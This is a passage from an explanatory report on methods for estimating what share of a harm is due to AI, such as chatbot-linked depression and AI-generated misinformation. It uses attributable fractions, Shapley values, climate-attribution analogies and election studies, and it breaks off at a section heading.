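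Daily users made up 12.5% of the depressed participants, so Miettinen's formula gives about 2% as the share of cases due to daily use. But Perlis and colleagues state that their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more, or with neither causing the other. In either case the true share could be zero, and the formula would still give 2% because it doesn't account for the direction of the effect.

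Erren and Morfeld think researchers should not calculate the share of harm due to an exposure until they have established that the exposure causes the harm. They object to an estimate that shift work was the second-largest occupational cause of cancer in Britain, after asbestos, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer had called it only "probably carcinogenic". They quote the epidemiologist Charles Poole's warning that these figures are "highly newsworthy and exceedingly liable to sensationalisation". An estimate that begins "if daily AI use causes depression" can still help a funder decide whether the question deserves a better study, but newspapers are likely to drop the "if".

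A better study would follow people over time. Parikh and colleagues outline one that would recruit adolescents never diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for twelve months through questionnaires and app logs, and see who becomes depressed. Starting with undiagnosed participants makes it less likely that depression explains the chatbot use, although teenagers prone to depression may still seek out chatbots before being diagnosed.

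### Whether the alternative is clear

Erren and Morfeld also object that a Britain with no shift work is "utopian", so an estimate of the cancers it would avoid has little practical meaning. A world without chatbots is easier to imagine, since it existed recently, but their users would spend that time on something else. Teenagers who would otherwise be asleep may have different risks from those who would otherwise be scrolling through social media, and the measured effect of chatbots depends on how many of each there are.

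The exposure is also hard to measure. Parikh and colleagues note that a chatbot adapts to each user and that companies update it between measurements. So two people who both report daily use may have had quite different experiences, and an estimate from last year's model may not apply to this year's.

### Whether the groups are comparable

Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, explain that adjustment requires two conditions. Exposure must be as good as random among people who share the same recorded characteristics, and each such group must include some unexposed people. In the town, the first condition would mean that only chance determined which lonely people used the chatbot.

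AI users differ from other people in many ways. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 34% of daily users had household incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of others, and only 7% were 65 or older, compared with 22%. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not rule out other influences, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses. In some groups, such as computer science students, there may soon be too few non-users for a comparison.

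Records of exposure are poor as well. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that only the company running a chatbot can see its conversations, and that AI companies don't let researchers collect them. Companies' usage data leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on this data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

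Even random errors in the records can change the answer. Suppose a fifth of the town's chatbot users tell a survey that they never use one, and that depressed users are as likely to do this as other users. The survey then counts 6,000 users as non-users, which raises the apparent risk among non-users from 10% to 10.4% and lowers the unadjusted fraction from 13% to 9.6%. If depressed users are more willing to admit their use, the survey can overstate the fraction instead.

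### Effects on people who don't use AI

The formulas use outcomes among non-users to estimate what would happen without AI, which is valid only if other people's AI use doesn't affect non-users. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption "no interference".

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. *Personal exposure* is a person's own use of AI. *Ambient exposure* comes from the surroundings, such as when an algorithm ranks someone's news feed, decides an insurance claim, or sets the order in which patients are seen in an emergency department. One person's use can also change what an algorithm shows to their friends.

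Such spillovers can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a tenth of the depression among the town's non-users, or 700 cases, occurred because friends and relatives withdrew into their chatbots. The non-users' risk is then too high to serve as a baseline. If the users' risk was inflated in the same proportion, they would have had 3,375 cases without any chatbots, instead of the 3,750 in the table. The chatbot therefore added 1,125 cases among users and 700 among non-users. Together these are 15.9% of all cases, compared with the formula's estimate of 6.5%. Spillovers can also be beneficial, for example if users who feel better give more support to their friends, in which case the formula overestimates the harm.

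### When nobody is unexposed

If everyone is exposed, p and p_c both equal 1, and both formulas reduce to (RR − 1) ÷ RR. Khosravi and Mansournia found that the study of coal and lung cancer treated each country's whole population as exposed to its coal plants, but used the proportion of men or women as the proportion exposed in Levin's formula, instead of 1. If that proportion is half and the relative risk is 1.2, this would give about 9% instead of 17%.

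Researchers have no unexposed group from which to calculate the relative risk, so they have to find another comparison. One option is a *staggered roll-out*, in which a product reaches some places before others. Suppose an app adds an AI companion in the north of a country in January and in the south in July. By June, new cases of depression per 10,000 teenagers have risen from 100 to 120 in the north and from 90 to 99 in the south. If the north would otherwise have gained the same 9 cases, the companion added 11, or 9% of the north's cases. If cases there would otherwise have grown by the same 10%, it added 10.

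Either way, the method assumes that the two regions would have followed the same trend without the feature, which is doubtful if the company launched first where loneliness was growing fastest. The comparison ends in July, when the south gets the feature too, so it can't detect harm that takes years to appear. It also measures only the effect of the new feature, because any AI that was already available in both regions affects both. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in safety filters and new regulations for the same kind of comparison.

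Comparing regions with high and low AI use requires the stronger assumption that, after adjustment for known differences, the regions would have had the same level of harm without AI. This assumption would fail if, for example, cities had more chatbot users and more depression for unrelated reasons. Even a real pattern across regions may not hold for individuals. Assuming that it does is known as the ecological fallacy, which Khosravi and Mansournia warn about in the coal study. A regional comparison does include harm to non-users within each region, which a comparison of individuals misses. It works less well for effects that cross borders, and Parikh and colleagues note that a single model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live.

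### Modelled counterfactuals and climate attribution

Climate scientists have no unexposed group, because there is only one atmosphere. Instead, they simulate the climate with and without greenhouse gas emissions to find out whether the emissions contributed to a heatwave. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes an influential study of the summer of 2003. Researchers counted how often temperatures crossed a threshold in each set of simulations, and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of crossing it.

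Climate scientists calculate this share the same way epidemiologists do. *Attribution for Climate Torts* (Saad, 2023) explains that they divide p₁, the probability of an event with human emissions, by p₀, its probability without them, to get the relative risk. Emissions raised the probability of a 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan from once in 3,000 years to once in 100, a relative risk of 30. The attributable fraction is (30 − 1) ÷ 30, or 97%. This figure applies to heatwaves of that size in general, some of which would still occur without the emissions.

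Researchers can also work from observed trends. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025) relates the hottest day of each year at Heathrow airport to average global temperature. The estimated probability that the temperature there exceeds 35°C in a given year rose from 4.5% in 1975 to 41.5% in 2025. Warming since 1975 therefore accounts for 89% of the present risk, if nothing else made the airport hotter. ISIpedia's *How much of this change is due to climate change* describes a related method that removes the warming trend from historical weather records, then runs a model of, for example, crop failure with both the original and the altered records.

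An equivalent study of AI might simulate how rumors spread through a social network with and without AI-written posts. It could include spillovers, and it wouldn't need any unexposed people. But it would have to predict what people would have written, read and believed without AI, and nobody has equations for this as reliable as the physics in climate models. Even with that physics, the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports low confidence for thunderstorms and tornadoes, because most global models don't represent small-scale processes well.

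Social scientists do build such models. *Impact of excessive social media use on adolescent depression* reports a simulation of French adolescents that closely matched observed rates of depression in France and then in the United States. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the model's prediction of what would happen without social media. A model that attributed the same rise in depression to pressure at school might fit just as well and would lead to a very different prediction.

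Climate research also shows why it matters to specify which harm the fraction covers. *A call to refine fire attribution*, on the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, notes that studies generally calculate how much climate change raised the chance of the weather conditions. These studies leave out sparks from power lines and the spread of housing into wildland. Similarly, even if AI wrote half of the false articles about an election, this would not mean that it caused half of the false beliefs.

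### Harm that comes earlier

AI may also bring forward a harm that would have occurred later anyway. In that case the fraction depends on when researchers stop counting. Talbot and colleagues define it at a time t:

- PAF(t) = 1 − F₀(t) ÷ F(t)

F(t) is the proportion of the population harmed by time t, and F₀(t) is the proportion who would have been harmed by then if nobody had been exposed. After one year, the town has 11,500 cases instead of 10,750, so the fraction is 6.5%. Suppose that after five years 30,000 people have been depressed at some point, compared with 29,400 without the chatbot. The fraction is only 2%, because most of the people affected early would have become depressed later. They were still ill for months or years longer, so a report should give that time as well as the number of cases.

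Erren and Morfeld point out that everyone dies once, so over a long enough period an exposure adds no deaths. It can only make them come sooner, so years of life lost are a better measure of harm than the number of deaths.

Studies that follow people over time often report a *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates of harm among exposed and unexposed people who have not yet been harmed. Many researchers put this number into Levin's or Miettinen's formula in place of the relative risk. Talbot and colleagues tested the practice in five sets of simulated data and got biased results in all of them, including one with no confounding and no early dropout.

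Their alternative uses the unexposed people to reconstruct the whole population. In the town, 14,000 of the 23,000 lonely people are non-users, so each of them counts as 23 ÷ 14 = 1.64 people. Of the 77,000 other people, 56,000 are non-users, so each of them counts as 77 ÷ 56 = 1.375. This weighting turns the 4,200 and 2,800 cases among non-users into 6,900 and 3,850, a total of the 10,750 cases expected without the chatbot. The full method also allows for people who leave the study before it ends. It assumes that their reasons for leaving are unrelated to their risk, and it performed poorly in the simulation where this was false. The assumption could easily be false in a study of chatbots, if people who are becoming depressed stop answering questionnaires.

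Another mistake is to ignore the delay between exposure and harm. Plass and colleagues note that analysts often compare this year's exposure with this year's disease, although smoking and air pollution act over decades. They recommend estimating past exposure, as researchers do when they count the packs of cigarettes a person has smoked in their lifetime. If chatbots weaken friendships over several years, any resulting depression today would depend on how people used earlier versions, and few surveys asked about that at the time.

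### Ranges of uncertainty

An attributable fraction should come with a range. Talbot and colleagues get one by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample at random from the participants, allowing repeats, and redo the whole calculation. They do this 200 times and form an interval from the spread of the results. For the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 1.46. If daily users' share of the depressed participants stays at 12.5%, the fraction ranges from about 1.2% to 2.9%.

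That range accounts only for chance differences in who took part. It excludes zero, even though Perlis and colleagues consider it quite possible that AI caused none of the depression. A larger survey would narrow the range without making it more likely that AI was the cause.

The choice of model can affect the estimate much more than the sample does. Plass and colleagues describe a study of deaths from fine-particle air pollution in the Nordic countries. From the same pollution and health data, the researchers estimated anywhere from 1,800 to 18,000 deaths, depending on which published curve they used to relate pollution to risk. Saad cites an estimate that climate change caused $67 billion of the $90 billion in damage from Hurricane Harvey, with a lower bound of $30 billion. The Royal Statistical Society notes that news stories often leave such ranges out of their headline findings. Researchers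 should show how the fraction of harm due to AI changes with different assumptions about confounding, spillovers and what people would have done without AI, and publish that range beside the statistical one.

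## Dividing a harm among causes that act together

Researchers can apply the single-exposure formulas to several causes of the same harm, one at a time. The resulting shares can add up to more than 100%.

In an imaginary country, a false rumor about a vaccine is spreading. Everyone sees AI-generated posts that repeat it and uses a social network whose algorithm ranks provocative posts highest. Of every 1,000 people, 30 refuse the vaccine.

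| Situation | Refusals per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Neither cause | 10 |
| AI falsehoods alone | 12 |
| Ranking algorithm alone | 14 |
| Both, as now | 30 |

Removing the AI falsehoods would lower refusals from 30 to 14, preventing 16, or 53%. Removing the algorithm would prevent 18, or 60%. These shares add up to 113%, but removing both causes would prevent only 20 refusals, or 67%, because 10 people would refuse anyway.

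### Why the shares overlap

Most of the 20 additional cases need both causes. Suppose the 2 people who would refuse because of the falsehoods alone are different people from the 4 who would refuse because of the algorithm alone. The other 14 refuse only because the algorithm showed them the falsehoods. Removing either cause prevents all 14 cases, so adding 16 and 18 counts them twice. If the two groups overlap, up to 16 cases need both causes.

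Epidemiologists often represent causes that act together with Kenneth Rothman's model, in which each case of a disease is a pie and each slice is a condition that the case needs. Removing any slice prevents the case. *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006) gives the example of an absent-minded man who leaves the gas on half the time, in a house whose fire alarm fails 1% of the time. A fire breaks out when both happen on the same day, and the probability of that is 0.5%. Turning off the gas would prevent all of these fires, and so would a reliable alarm, so each cause accounts for 100% of them.

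If the alarm failed twice as often, the gas would cause twice as many fires, even though the man was no more forgetful. The effect of AI falsehoods also depends on their surroundings. They add 2 cases per 1,000 people without the ranking algorithm and 16 with it, so an estimate from one social network may be badly wrong for another.

The sum has no upper limit. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, quote Rothman's remark that the total for all causes is "not 100% but infinity". For example, every refusal also requires that someone offer the vaccine, which adds another 100%. But no one can prevent more than 100% of the cases. Once removing the falsehoods has prevented the 14 refusals, removing the algorithm can't prevent them again.

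The shares attributed to each cause can total more than 100% even after statistical adjustment. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, cite a study of astrocytoma, a brain tumor, in children. After adjusting each factor for the other, its researchers attributed 55.8% of cases to birthweight and 52.1% to the mother's consumption of processed meat. These shares total 107.9%, although the two factors together accounted for 79.1% of cases. Adjustment allows for people with one exposure being more likely to have the other, but a case that needs both exposures still counts toward each.

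Sometimes the shares fail to add up only because of the formula. Erren and Morfeld imagine a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Levin's formula gives shares of 16.7% and 37.5%, a total of 54.2%, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44.4% of cases. The formula overstates each share because it leaves the other exposure's additional cases out of the total. Counting the cases directly gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%.

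### Removing the causes in order

The 20 additional cases can be divided in several ways:

| Rule | AI falsehoods | Ranking algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the falsehoods first | 16 | 4 | – |
| Remove the algorithm first | 2 | 18 | – |
| Average the two orders | 9 | 11 | – |
| Report the interaction separately | 2 | 4 | 14 |

Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced *sequential attributable fractions* in 1995. Their method removes the causes one at a time and counts the further cases that each removal prevents. Removing the falsehoods first lowers refusals from 30 to 14, so their share is 53%. Removing the algorithm next lowers refusals from 14 to 10, so its share is 13%. If the algorithm is removed first, its share is 60% and the falsehoods' share is 7%. The cause removed first is credited with all 14 cases due to the interaction. The total is 67% in either order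 because refusals always fall from 30 to 10.

Policy sometimes determines the order in which to count the causes. If a government has already decided to ban the algorithm, it needs to know how many more cases a rule against AI falsehoods would prevent, which is 2. Ferguson and O'Connell estimate, using simulated data modelled on a large stroke study, that eliminating diabetes would prevent another 2.3% of strokes if smoking and high blood pressure had already been eliminated.

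The changes can be partial. *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (Eide, 2008) cites an Italian estimate that 15.0% of breast cancers might be avoidable if everyone consumed at least a certain amount of beta-carotene. Adding a minimum for vitamin E raised the figure to 21.5%, so vitamin E's sequential share was 6.5%. A regulator could do the same calculation for a limit on how far an algorithm promotes unverified posts.

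When no policy settles the order, researchers have to justify one. Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the cause that has the largest individual share. In their example of chronic cough, smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%, leaving 10.0% for dust. This order suits a health agency that plans to tackle the biggest cause first. It is harder to defend as a way of assigning blame, because the biggest cause is also assigned every case it shares with the others.

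Mason and Tu prefer to follow the causal sequence. Smoking in pregnancy can lead to low birthweight, which can lead to intellectual disability, so they would count smoking first and attribute only the remainder to birthweight. For AI, someone might instead count the causes in the order they arrived. Social networks had ranking algorithms before generative AI, and in the example the algorithm alone raised refusals from 10 to 14. The falsehoods then raised them from 14 to 30, so this rule attributes 16 cases to AI. An AI developer could answer that its tools would have added only 2 cases without the social network's algorithm. Knowing which came first doesn't establish whether the developer or the social network is responsible for the other 14.

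One cause may also affect another. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) gives the example of a change of diet, which can lower blood pressure and so leave less for a later blood pressure treatment to do. Likewise, people may write AI falsehoods partly because the algorithm gives them an audience. If removing the algorithm would therefore lower refusals to 11 instead of 12, the algorithm’s share when removed first is 19 cases, and the remaining falsehoods account for 1. Researchers who treat the two causes as independent would miss this effect.

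### Averaging over all orders

Eide and Gefeller also proposed the *average attributable fraction*, which is the average of a cause's sequential fractions over every possible order. With two causes there are only two orders:

- AI falsehoods: (16 + 2) ÷ 2 = 9 cases, or 30%
- ranking algorithm: (4 + 18) ÷ 2 = 11 cases, or 37%

This calculation is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. It is the only rule that meets these four conditions. The shares add up to the total, causes with identical effects get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. Finally, if researchers combine two harms, a cause's share of the combined cases is the sum of its shares of each.

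Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, cite this kind of uniqueness in favor of the method. But with two causes, the conditions require an equal split of the interaction. The falsehoods' 9 cases are the 2 they cause alone plus half of the 14, and the algorithm's 11 are the 4 it causes alone plus the other half. Dividing the 14 in proportion to what each cause does alone might seem fairer, and would give the falsehoods 22% and the algorithm 44%. That rule breaks only the condition about combining harms, which has little to do with fairness. But it can't divide the house fires, because neither the gas nor the broken alarm starts a fire alone. Neither rule considers who knew about the danger or could have prevented it cheaply.

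Ferguson and colleagues suggest giving more weight to orders that are more plausible. If the government is three times as likely to act against the falsehoods first, the falsehoods' share rises to 42% and the algorithm's falls to 25%, which reverses their ranking.

An average can also hide a wide spread. Here, the falsehoods' average of 9 cases is midway between 2 and 16. Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, proposes reporting how much a cause's contribution varies between orders. In a study of heart attacks, smoking's share was 21%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Kargin is mistaken, however, to use these deviations to test which causes are statistically significant, because they come from the order of removal, not from chance differences in who took part. A larger study therefore wouldn't make them disappear.

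The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of causes, and ten causes can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. A computer can use a random sample of the orders instead of all of them. For 25 genetic variants, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the exact calculation would take just over three years on a desktop computer, while a random sample of 1,000 orders took about two minutes.

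Finding the risks to put into the calculation is much harder. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes the usual method, in which researchers relabel everyone in their data as unexposed, use a statistical model to predict each person's risk, and add up the predictions. This works if the data include people with different combinations of exposures. In the invented country everyone is exposed to both causes, so researchers can observe only one of the four risks, and an error in any of the other three would change the split. The joint share of 67% is easier to estimate than its division because, of those three, it depends only on the risk with neither cause.

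### Reporting the interaction separately

Researchers can also leave the interaction undivided. The falsehoods alone add 2 cases and the algorithm alone adds 4, so the interaction is the other 14 of the 20. Studies often do this calculation with relative risks. *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders* (2025), which uses a survey of Korean workers, gives these formulas:

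- excess risk due to interaction = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1
- proportion of risk due to interaction = excess risk due to interaction ÷ RR₁₁

RR₁₁ is the relative risk with both exposures, and RR₁₀ and RR₀₁ are the relative risks with each exposure alone, all compared with neither exposure. In the example these are 3, 1.2 and 1.4. The excess is 3 − 1.2 − 1.4 + 1 = 1.4, and the proportion is 1.4 ÷ 3 = 47%, or 14 of the 30 cases.

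The size of an interaction depends on how the effects are expected to combine without it. If the two effects multiplied, refusals would be 10 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 16.8 per 1,000 people. This rate shows no interaction if effects are expected to multiply, but an interaction of 0.8 cases per 1,000 if they are expected to add. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains that neither the additive nor the multiplicative scale points to a particular biological mechanism, and describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects so that readers can check both scales. The additive scale is the appropriate one for dividing a number of cases among causes.

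*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) extends the idea to every case by giving each class of causal pie a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%. In the example, such a division would be 33% for cases that need neither cause, 7% for the falsehoods alone, 13% for the algorithm alone and 47% for the two together.

Fuchs and Berger object that averaging is an attempt to "divide the indivisible". They would attribute directly to each cause only the cases that removing it would prevent after all the other causes had been removed, and would report the shared part separately. The falsehoods' direct share is then 7% and the algorithm's is 13%. These are useful minimums, but they are misleading without the shared part. If an AI developer and a social network each published only its direct share, together they would account for 6 of the 20 cases. In the house with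 the broken alarm, each cause's direct share is zero.

### A share is not the number of cases a measure would prevent

The falsehoods' average share is 9 cases, but removing them would prevent 16 if the algorithm stayed and 2 if it had already gone. A government that relied on the average share could therefore misjudge a measure that eliminates AI falsehoods. Suppose the algorithm is staying and the measure is worth its cost if it prevents at least 12 cases. The government would reject it, although it would prevent 16. If the government was about to ban the algorithm anyway, and the measure had to prevent at least 5 cases to be worth its cost, the measure would seem worthwhile but would prevent only 2.

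Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value works better than a simple comparison with and without one party when several parties contribute to an outcome. It helps when causes can replace each other, as in the earlier example of two interchangeable AI models, where removing either one prevents 5 cases of fraud and removing both prevents 100. A model accounts for 5 cases if it is removed first and 95 if it is removed second. The Shapley value averages the two, so each model's share is 50. This is a more sensible way to split the cost of a victims' fund than 5 each, which would leave 90 cases unpaid for. But a company deciding whether to withdraw its model still needs the smaller figure, 5. Courts have their own rules for dividing damages and need not follow either figure.

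### How grouping changes the shares

An average share also depends on how researchers list the causes. Suppose they divide the ranking algorithm into two parts, one that predicts which posts will provoke a reaction and one that moves those posts to the top. Neither part has any effect without the other. There are now three causes, which can be removed in six orders. In two of these orders the falsehoods go first, and removing them prevents 16 cases each time. In the other four, at least one part of the algorithm has already been removed, so removing the falsehoods prevents only 2. The average for the falsehoods is (2 × 16 + 4 × 2) ÷ 6 = 6.7 cases. Their share has fallen from 30% to 22%, and the algorithm's has risen from 37% to 44%, although nothing in the country has changed.

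Dividing the falsehoods instead has the same effect. If either of two AI models could have supplied all of them, the falsehoods disappear only when both models are removed. Both are removed before the algorithm in two of the six orders, so their combined share is again 22%, or 11% each.

Each cause's share also depends on which other causes researchers count. Suppose nobody would refuse the vaccine without some distrust of doctors. If researchers include distrust as a third cause, it gets 59% of all 30 cases, the algorithm 22% and the falsehoods 19%. A company could therefore reduce its apparent share by persuading researchers to count more background conditions.

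Researchers can limit the problem by choosing the groups before they see the results, and by dividing the harm between broad groups first and then within each one. The falsehoods' share would then stay at 30% however many parts the algorithm had. The choice of broad groups would still affect the result, but not the number of cases that removing all the AI falsehoods would prevent, which is 16 under all these lists.

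## Measuring AI's share of misinformation

A false post usually does harm only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it. AI's share of misinformation can therefore be measured at four stages: the misleading posts that people publish, the views those posts receive, the false beliefs they cause, and the behavior that follows, such as refusing a vaccine. Most published figures give AI's share of posts, because posts are easier to count than beliefs. But AI's share can rise or fall from one stage to the next. For example, people may see AI-generated posts more often than other misleading posts but find them less convincing.

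Music streaming shows how much AI's share of uploads can differ from its share of listening, because one company can count both. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and even that overstates how much people listen to them, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

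Part of the gap arises because new uploads compete with decades of older recordings. Another part comes from Deezer's policy of keeping the AI-generated tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which has excluded more than 42 million tracks so far. The gap could be much smaller on a service that recommended AI music, and it could be reversed on a social network whose algorithm favored AI-generated images.

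AI-generated music can reach many people even when it makes up a small share of listening. In November, Deezer (2026) reported that, according to its internal data, 57% of people had fully AI-generated music in their playlists. In a survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If both figures described the same population, at least 31% of people would be mistaken about their own playlists. Surveys that ask people how much AI-generated misinformation they have seen are likely to be at least as unreliable, because the people who make it often want it to pass as real.

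### Detecting AI content and finding a baseline

Participants in a workshop that Lai and colleagues held on measuring the effects of generative AI identified four questions that researchers need to answer first: how to detect AI-generated content, what baseline to use, whether the system being studied is a controlled one such as a hospital or a sprawling one such as public debate, and what else influences that system. All four issues make AI's share of misinformation difficult to measure.

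There are three main ways to detect AI content. People can look for signs such as asymmetrical faces, which become rarer as the technology improves. Software can classify content automatically, with varying reliability. The tools that create content can also attach a record of its origin, such as a digital watermark, but propagandists can remove or fake watermarks, and it is hard to ensure that everyone who offers an open-source model adds them.

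Researchers lack a reliable baseline for misinformation because nobody counted it consistently before generative AI. Lai and colleagues note that most work on disinformation consists of separate case studies, which can't be added up into a rate. Researchers do have earlier figures for online scams, because victims reported their losses to the authorities for years.

Each step from publication to behavior may also need its own baseline. Lai and colleagues consider the fear that fabricated scientific articles will erode trust in science. Researchers would need to know how many unreliable articles there were before AI. They could count retractions from public databases, but would need journals' help to count rejected papers. They would also need earlier surveys of trust in science. With only the article counts, they could show that fabricated articles had become more common, but not that trust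 had changed.

### AI-generated posts on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) provides the most detailed count of AI misinformation on a social network. It uses Community Notes, which X users write to explain why a post is misleading. A note becomes visible to everyone only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. The researchers collected 91,452 posts with such notes from January 2023 to January 2025, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to check whether each note referred to AI-generated content. The model identified 4,577 posts, or 5%.

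This method misses posts whose notes correct a false claim without mentioning that the picture was synthetic. To check the results, three research assistants each reviewed 400 posts along with their notes. On average, they judged 75% of the posts in the AI group to be AI-generated, but also 22% of the posts in the other group. The other group is 19 times as large, so if these judgments were correct and held for the whole collection, about 25% of the posts would be AI-generated instead of 5%. The assistants often disagreed with one another, so they may well have been wrong, but the true share could still be several times the published one. A larger collection of posts would not resolve this uncertainty.

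AI-generated posts spread somewhat further than the others. On average they received 8% more views, 21% more reposts and 49% more likes. Their share of views was therefore about 5.4%, barely higher than their share of posts. After adjusting for media type, follower count and other account characteristics, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found 10% more views, 11% more reposts and 34% more likes. Measuring reach by likes would greatly exaggerate the difference in how many people saw the posts. People may also like an AI-generated picture because it is funny. Entertainment was the subject of 30% of the AI-generated posts in a sample of 3,000, compared with 17% of the others.

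The study concludes that AI-generated posts are slightly less believable, but its figures are less clear than that:

| Believability | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45% | 42% |
| Medium | 23% | 28% |
| Low | 32% | 30% |

AI-generated posts were more often rated high or low. If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, the averages are almost identical, at 2.13 and 2.12. These ratings also came from GPT-4 Turbo, which had been told that every post was misleading. They are predictions of what a general audience would find plausible, and the researchers did not ask any readers what they believed.

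The larger problem is that the sample contains only flagged posts. Suppose 8% of flagged posts are AI-generated. If users flag AI-generated posts twice as often as other misleading posts, because errors such as six-fingered hands are easy to point out, the share among all misleading posts is only 4%. If they flag them half as often, because good fakes go unnoticed, it is 15%. We can't tell from flagged posts alone which figure is closer to the truth. Selection can also distort the comparison of reach. If an obscure post is more likely to get a note when it contains an obvious fake, the flagged AI-generated posts will include more obscure ones, and their average reach will understate how far AI-generated posts spread.

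The count also can't show how many misleading posts there would have been without AI.

### The elections of 2023 and 2024

Many experts expected AI-generated misinformation to disrupt the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that it had little effect. They collected counts from several countries:

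| Place | Items counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content reviewed by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |
| Various countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

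The Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined.

In all these counts, most election misinformation used older methods, such as real pictures with false captions. The counts are less informative about AI's share of the harm. Most depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine. All except the Indian and Turing counts, which were limited to viral content, also give an obscure post the same weight as one that millions of people saw. For example, two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording that seemed to show a pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud went viral. Any of these counts would treat it as one item. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain the pro-Russian candidate's win better than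 the recording does. That is plausible, but the same distrust may have made the recording more effective, so both explanations could be true.

Simon and Altay also give reasons to expect a small effect. For a greater quantity of misinformation to do harm, AI must increase misinformation more than reliable information, and the additional misinformation must reach people and persuade them. They consider reaching people the main obstacle. The internet already contained more falsehoods than anyone could read, and a small group who seek them out account for most of the consumption. If these people already have as much as they want, new misinformation will mostly replace what they would have read anyway. Better quality may not increase the effect much either, because people who want to believe a story will accept a crude fake, and others judge a video largely by who shared it.

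Persuasion is difficult even for campaigns with large budgets. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects. Another experiment removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their political knowledge, polarization, opinions of the candidates and turnout did not differ detectably from those of people who still saw the advertisements.

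The essay's weakest argument is that large effects would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. This gives reason to doubt that AI moved millions of votes, but an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election and still be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence does not exclude subtler influence. AI can also do harm without changing votes. The Turing researchers found that people had used it to incite hatred against politicians.

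The essay also relies on an analysis of AI use in elections worldwide, which found that people could have made the same deceptive content cheaply without AI. This shows that AI could have simply replaced other ways of making that content, but a propagandist who could have paid an actor to imitate a politician's voice might not have done so without AI.

### Evidence since then

A study of a Russian propaganda website provides some evidence that AI increases the supply of misinformation. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that the site published more articles on more topics after it began using AI. Readers found these articles just as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. If each article was also read by as many people as before, the site's influence would have grown in proportion to its output. But the comparison does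 not show how many people read the additional articles outside the experiment.

Chatbots have also become much more persuasive than Simon and Altay assumed. They wrote that language models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. Chen, Kalla and Le later tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in two survey experiments, and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). In an American experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favored her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump after talking with one that favored him. The effects were larger in Canada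 and Poland.

On the other hand, people seldom use chatbots for politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, whose experiment is described below, cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore expect that it will remain hard to change public opinion durably and on a large scale. They think AI will have the greatest political effects where it lets groups with few resources produce content they couldn't before, and where governments build their own narratives into the technology.

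### How much one conversation persuades

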